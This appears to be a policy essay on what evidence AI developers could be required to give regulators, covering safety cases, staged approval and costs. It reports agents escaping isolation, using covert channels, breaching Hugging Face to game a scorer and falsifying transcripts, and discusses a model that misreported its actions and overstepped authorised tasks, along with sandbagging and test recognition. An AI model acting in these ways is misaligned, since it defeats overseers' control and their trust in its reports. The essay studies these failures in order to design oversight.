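Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a billion if a safety argument is sound, but one argument in 1,000 is flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the overall risk, which is 100 times the original estimate. Reviewers can therefore sometimes learn more by looking for mistakes in a safety argument than by refining its final number.

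Research on dangerous viruses is a closer comparison for AI, because the same experiment hasn't already happened thousands of times in nature. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review, in which reviewers had to find that a project's benefits justified its risks, that no safer method would work equally well, and that the laboratory could contain the virus. The review covered only government-funded research.

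No AI system has yet caused a disaster on this scale, and the best evidence that one might comes from smaller failures. METR has counted 44 incidents in which a leading developer's agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents make some steps towards a disaster more credible, but they don't show how likely the remaining steps are. Sceptics who call the risk speculative are right that this evidence isn't comparable to watching a virus spread between ferrets, but they have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument to show that the danger is negligible.

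Harm can also spread through a whole society without any single disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport, where investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the companies have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Laboratory tests before release would probably miss harm like that of social media, because it would emerge from years of use by millions of people. This feature can therefore support demands for outside review before a dangerous step as well as for careful measurement long after release.

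### Harm before release

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It had denied many of the agents in these experiments access to the internet and to each other, but they got around both restrictions. They used shared internal software as a message board. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity disabled the shared software on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed testing within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

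In the test, agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. When agents got stuck on these tasks, many looked for ways to cheat, and they soon built a new message board. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with the breach the next day.

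METR concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already work out the hidden answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had reached those answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

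METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A regulator using such transcripts as evidence would need a way to check that the system under test hadn't edited them.

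At the equivalent stage, a drug company must get past a 30-day FDA review before it gives a new drug to anyone, even though it is years away from selling it. Regulators have also learned to limit how many people a first trial can harm. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 only minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and all six suffered organ failure. The next year, European regulators advised companies to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and no outside body had to approve the tests or the number of agents.

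OpenAI had also turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that its normal settings for customers could make attacks on its infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. METR didn't check these findings.

Evidence due at release would have come too late to prevent the attack. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it might never have reached a release review. President Trump's June order has the same gap, since its voluntary review also takes place before release. California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but developers don't need anyone's approval to start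 a test.

Release is still a sensible deadline for evidence about what customers might do with a model. But the deadline should be earlier for a system that can attack other people's computers during a test, before that test starts. Developers can't supply the results of a test they haven't run. Drugmakers address this problem with animal studies and small first doses. An AI developer could similarly test its containment before putting a powerful model inside, and start with a few agents. It would then have to show that it could contain a dangerous model, which is easier than showing that the model is harmless.

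### Whether engineering and gradual trust are enough

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give two replies that apply to several of these features. They call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that developers already test for it. They also argue that a system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones.

Some evidence from 2026 supports their first reply. Anthropic's tests found less misaligned behaviour in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's monitors flagged the July agents' actions when staff ran the monitors afterwards. But OpenAI already had such monitors in July and hadn't applied them to these tests, and a technical solution helps only if the company uses it. Calling something an engineering problem also doesn't show that companies should decide for themselves when it is solved. Metal fatigue in the Comet was an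 engineering problem too, and regulators came to require evidence about fatigue before an airliner could carry passengers.

Their second reply fits the incident less well. OpenAI had given the agents a very minor job, solving exercises in a sealed environment, yet they obtained access that nobody had granted them. Promoting a system gradually lets employers control the access they grant, but it doesn't prevent the system from obtaining more. Gradual promotion also assumes that good behaviour in small matters predicts good behaviour in large ones, and this assumption is weakest for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

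Still, the agents caused an outage, left tens of thousands of messages and did no damage to OpenAI's customers. These facts count against the idea that today's systems can deceive everyone while waiting for their chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's replies are better reasons to think developers could meet a stricter standard than reasons not to set one.

### Which differences matter

The table sorts the six features by how much they distinguish AI from older technologies and lists the evidence each would justify asking for.

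| Feature | How different AI is | Evidence it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| The system may recognise tests | Almost unique, because nobody has to design the cheating | Measured recognition rates alongside safety results, and monitoring of real use |
| No theory predicts its behaviour | Different in degree from drugs | Tests that resemble real use, repeated for each new version |
| It has no fixed use | Different in degree from drugs and computers | Tests by the developer for dangers common to all uses, and by customers for each high-stakes use |
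| Copies share faults | Different in degree from aircraft and software, though published weights are harder to recall than either | A gradual release and a tested way to withdraw the model; for published weights, tests with the safeguards removed |
| Harm may be irreversible | Shared with pathogen research | Outside review of the safety argument, including the chance that it is wrong, and long-term measurement of slower harms |
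| Harm can come before release | The timing is shared with drug trials, but a drug can't break out of its own trial | Proof against realistic attacks that containment and monitoring work, before risky tests begin |

Only two of these features are close to unique, and both weaken the evidence from ordinary tests. A system might behave well because it recognises the test, or it might escape its containment and interfere with the test. If either happens, another 10,000 tests of the same kind will add very little evidence. The stricter standard these features justify would therefore mainly require different kinds of evidence, such as attempts by outsiders to breach the containment and records the system can't edit.

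The features that differ only in degree matter more when they occur together. Suppose a model has a fault that appears only when it isn't being tested. If a company runs the model for 100 customers and watches it closely, it may discover the fault after a day of failures and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights and a million people download them, it can't remove the fault from their copies. Regulators could reasonably accept the same test results in the first case and reject them in the second.

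## What a stricter standard that can be met would contain

To accept test results from one developer and reject the same results from another, a regulator has to know why the results make a particular release safe, and can't learn that from a list of scores. The main proposal for getting that explanation is the safety case. Britain introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and operators of offshore oil platforms have to write them too. Several researchers and companies now want AI developers to write them as well.

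### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* state what "safe enough" means. The *scope* describes the model, the people who can use it and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The *evidence* includes test results and expert reports. The *argument* explains why this evidence shows the developer has met the objectives. A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the burden of proof falls on the developer.

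Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires an argument. A developer who has followed every recommended procedure still has to explain why doing so makes the model safe. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said that detailed design rules didn't encourage companies to assess the safety of a whole system.

A safety case also requires less than a proof. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". It wants a clear argument that other people can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

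Even that limit is hard to support. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a chatbot, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. Nobody can run enough tests to establish such a low figure directly, so Buhl and colleagues argue instead that the model isn't capable of causing the harm even if it tries.

### A model that can't attack a hospital

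Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and set out its usual steps. Suppose a developer has to show that its model couldn't help an amateur shut down a hospital's computer network. It could argue as follows:

1. Security experts have listed the ways in which an amateur with the model might attack a hospital, and every attack on the list has five stages.
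2. The experts have built practice networks that are easier to attack than a real hospital's, so a model that fails on these would also fail on a real one.
3. The developer has trained a copy of the model specifically to attack the practice networks. In 300 attempts, it never got past the second stage.
4. This training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model won't become much more capable while the case is valid, even if users connect it to other software.
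6. The experts are about as good at thinking of attacks as the amateurs and the model would be.

By the rule of three, the 300 failures show only that the success rate is below 1 in 100, so if amateurs made 10,000 attempts, up to 100 could succeed. The argument gets most of its strength from the margin, meaning how far short of success the model falls. A model that never gets past stage two is probably a long way from completing stage five, so its failures should reassure the reviewer much more than those of a model that often reached stage four, even though neither ever succeeded.

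The argument weakens as AI improves, and the fifth step can fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the whole attack would take an expert 40 hours and the model can handle tasks that take an expert five. If better prompts and supporting software double the length of task it can handle every six months, an amateur could use the same model for the whole attack after 18 months. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore allows for a year of such improvements and requires a new case once they exceed that allowance.

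The fourth step fails if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues recommend training it on human demonstrations, because a model that still fails after this training probably can't carry out the demonstrated methods, though it might be able to use others. The sixth step fails once the model can devise attacks that the experts can't. If a new model completes the practice attacks, the third step is false and the developer needs a different argument.

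### Arguments for more capable models

Clymer and colleagues describe three alternatives. In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model could do the harm but shows that nobody, including the model, can get around the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model reliably behaves as intended even though it could cause a catastrophe. In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge the model safe and are at least as reliable as human experts.

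Outsiders can test a control argument by attacking the safeguards, as OpenAI's agents effectively did in July. A trustworthiness argument is much harder to test, because the developer has to show that the model isn't just behaving well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect this to require fundamental research advances. A deference argument has the same problem, since it first requires showing that the AI advisers are trustworthy.

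A standard that developers can meet today would therefore have to rest mainly on inability and control. Until researchers find a better way to check how a system behaves, a regulator could refuse to accept good behaviour in tests as the only protection against a catastrophe.

### When a safety case is only paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an official review, concluded in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the danger. Its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

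People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and this confirmation bias could affect AI developers too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Clymer and colleagues propose putting the model "on trial". Reviewers would read the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. An opponent might still help. Frances Kelsey played a similar role at the FDA when she kept asking for better data on thalidomide.

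Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers start the safety case too late. Developers build a model and then look for reasons to think it safe, whereas aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. They want developers to start the case before development and record choices such as whether to remove text about weapons from the training data. Managers would also keep a log of hazards and who must deal with each. Otherwise, they warn, a case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

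They also want evidence about the organisation, and the July attack supports that request. No test of the model would have revealed that OpenAI's staff would let the agents continue after a security alert.

Developers could adopt most of these suggestions now. But starting early doesn't provide the missing theory of how models behave, so a developer who removes text about weapons from the training data still has to test what the model has learned. AI safety cases will therefore depend more on tests than aircraft safety cases do.

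### Dangers that nobody has listed

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examine the policies that five leading developers had published by early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of AI catastrophe, published their essay, though they don't speak for the whole institute. The three writers object that each company lists the dangers it can foresee and guards against those. None estimates the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of.

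For example, Anthropic promised in a policy to make a compelling case that it had left no substantial danger unexamined, but it made no commitments there about highly persuasive AI, on the grounds that nobody understood such AI well enough. Collman and colleagues also accuse companies of treating a test result as the most a model can do, when a user may later get it to do more.

They want companies to put probabilities on all of this, even if the figures are guesses. An obvious objection is that a company can easily manipulate a guess about unlisted dangers. Koessler and colleagues thought even estimates of familiar AI risks were too unreliable to determine whether to release a model.

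A rough figure can still be useful. Suppose a developer puts the combined risk from every danger on its list at 1 in 100,000 a year, and also sees a 1 in 20 chance that it has missed a danger with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The possible omission adds 1/20 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is five times the risk from the whole list. The developer should probably spend its next million dollars looking for dangers it has missed.

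Better estimates might not satisfy Collman and colleagues, who think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding. That is a reason to stop before building such a system, but a much weaker reason to reject a safety case for a model that can't attack a hospital.

### Approval in stages

A safety case offers little protection if nobody can reject it. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from the FAA's certification of aircraft, a regulator could stop a developer at several points. The scheme covers models that take more than some large amount of computation to train, and it works like this:

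1. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, forecasts its capabilities and agrees to security measures, which the regulator verifies.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, it specifies what the model must satisfy before release. The developer plans experiments to test each requirement.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
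4. If the model passes, the regulator sets out how the company may deploy it and which precautions must continue.

Requiring permission before training addresses the risk that a model could cause harm during testing. Agreeing on the experiments in advance makes it harder for a developer to report only the tests its model passes.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a full list of requirements or reliable experiments for them. Companies might also use an unapproved model internally, and the amount of computation may be a poor guide to danger. The paper points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010, but this figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in aircraft that the FAA had certified.

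In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that the comparison between AI and drugs fits badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks may spread from one place to another, and many companies take part in building and using a system. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would be unsuitable, but that regulators could overcome some of these problems as testing improves and they learn from other kinds of AI rules.

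*Certified Safe* partly deals with the first difficulty by having the regulator approve one model for particular conditions of use. It is less clear what should happen when a bank connects the approved model to software that the regulator has never seen. The regulator could require a new case for high-stakes uses, but somebody would have to decide which uses are high-stakes.

### What developers proposed in 2026

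Some leading developers asked for stricter standards in 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July. In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the company's call for mandatory national rules, including common tests and independent assessments, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He would apply them only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems.

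On September 29 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover deployment. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block further progress, and storing agents' records where nobody can alter them. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star". By November 18 it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

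Twelve days later, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

The table compares these proposals with two from researchers.

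| Proposal | What the developer must show | Main evidence | When | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Affirmative safety* | Each listed risk is below a set ceiling | The model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and the company's safety practices | Before development or deployment | A regulator |
| *Certified Safe* | The model meets requirements set for it | Experiments planned in advance | Before training and before release | A regulator |
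| OpenAI's training guidelines, September | The training run is safe enough | Tests of alignment, containment and monitoring | Before reinforcement learning | Senior OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Safeguards are sufficient for the next level | Tests of capability and of monitoring | Before crossing each limit | Left open |
| Lehane's national rules, September | The system meets common safety requirements | Common tests and independent assessments | Left open | Left to Congress |

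OpenAI's training guidelines set a deadline earlier than release, but the company would judge its own evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give approval, and he would like to add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems sensible, because a company with good containment could otherwise learn very little about its model's intentions.

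OpenAI's November proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But the company's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A regulator would need its own way to measure perplexity before it could enforce such a limit.

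### How company policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it compares them with a stated limit, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for these decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept for each kind of danger.

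The graders scored every company on each criterion, from 0 for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none committed to a process for finding new kinds of danger, which supports part of Collman and colleagues' complaint.

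These marks measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. A careful company that publishes little will score badly. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

The policies have also changed since. A revised edition of the study still grades Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version that dropped the pledge to pause. It also does not grade the framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements.

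A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would score 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risks. A regulator could reasonably demand clear responsibility for safety decisions now, since some companies already promise it. If it also required a precise estimate of catastrophe risk for approval, it would be asking for something even the best policies don't provide.

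### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

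The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was less likely to give up early, but it sometimes tried to use outside tools without permission, even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to train a model to keep working when it meets obstacles while staying within its limits.

The decision shows that a company can apply a standard that its own product fails. But outsiders can't tell by how much the model failed or whether the previous model should have passed, so they can't judge from the decision whether the standard was high enough.

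A failed test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure that staff had seen while using a model built for long tasks. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed them.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models are seriously deceptive, and a test catches 60 of these but wrongly fails 45 of the 900 honest models. Of the 105 models that fail, 60 are deceptive, so failing raises the chance that a model is deceptive from 10 per cent to about 57 per cent. Of the 895 that pass, 40 are deceptive, so passing lowers the chance only to about 4.5 per cent.

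If deceptive models often recognise the test, the test might catch only 20 of them. A model that passes would then have about an 8.6 per cent chance of being deceptive, only slightly lower than before the test. A model that fails would still have about a 31 per cent chance.

OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further by rewarding the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This might fix the fault, or it might teach the model to hide it in that test. A reviewer should therefore give the retrained model new tests that the developer hasn't used in training.

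### A standard that developers could meet

Suppose the developer in the hospital example trains a new model that completes some of the practice attacks. The developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable, so it has to make a control argument. Before running any more risky tests, it would have to show an outside reviewer that the model can't escape the test environment. The reviewer would try to break the containment and could stop the tests if the attempt succeeded.

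Before release, the developer would have to show that its safeguards prevent customers from using the model to attack a hospital. The reviewer would choose some of the tests and keep them secret until the developer had finished training. A serious failure would block the release until the developer had explained and fixed it. If the model passed, the developer could offer it to a limited group of customers, monitor their use and expand access in stages. The approval would expire after a fixed period, or earlier if someone found a way round the safeguards.

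In this example, the developer has to name the harm and explain why its safeguards are sufficient, and somebody else has to be able to reject that explanation. Nobody has to prove that the model is aligned or put an exact probability on catastrophe. The developer probably couldn't make a case for publishing this model's weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

### What stricter evidence would cost

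OpenAI says its own stricter requirements already slow its releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that better security has caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Outside approval would probably add more delay. If a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a month, a three-month review would cost $3 billion. To justify that cost, the review would have to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 3 in 1,000. The delay would cost much less if the new model were only slightly better than the one customers already have. Reviewers could shorten the delay by checking evidence during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

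Large companies can afford safety cases more easily than small ones. A $20 million case would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent at one that earns $200 million. Lehane's proposal would spare developers far from the frontier, but a small company that caught up would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor to OpenAI. A regulator could reduce large companies' advantage by publishing standard tests and model arguments that anyone may reuse.

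Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi. If they controlled it, they could write rules that suit their own products. Independent members would help, but the body would still need experts, many of whom work for the companies.

Politicians might also misuse their power to approve models. Safety cases leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement, so an official who disliked a company or its model's political answers could reject the argument as unconvincing. ARI has already complained that the White House blocks models on unspecified criteria. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning parts of safety cases into fixed standards, which would leave officials less room for favouritism. Feakins and colleagues object that fixed standards defeat the purpose of a safety case, which is to make developers think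 about the particular system.

A legislature could set the procedure in law but leave developers some flexibility in how they argue that a model is safe. It could require the regulator to publish its criteria, give written reasons for a refusal and let the developer appeal to a court. It could also set a deadline after which the developer may go ahead, so that officials can't block a model by doing nothing. But an overworked agency might then let a dangerous model through by default. The FDA could let drugs through this way until 1962, when Congress required its explicit approval.
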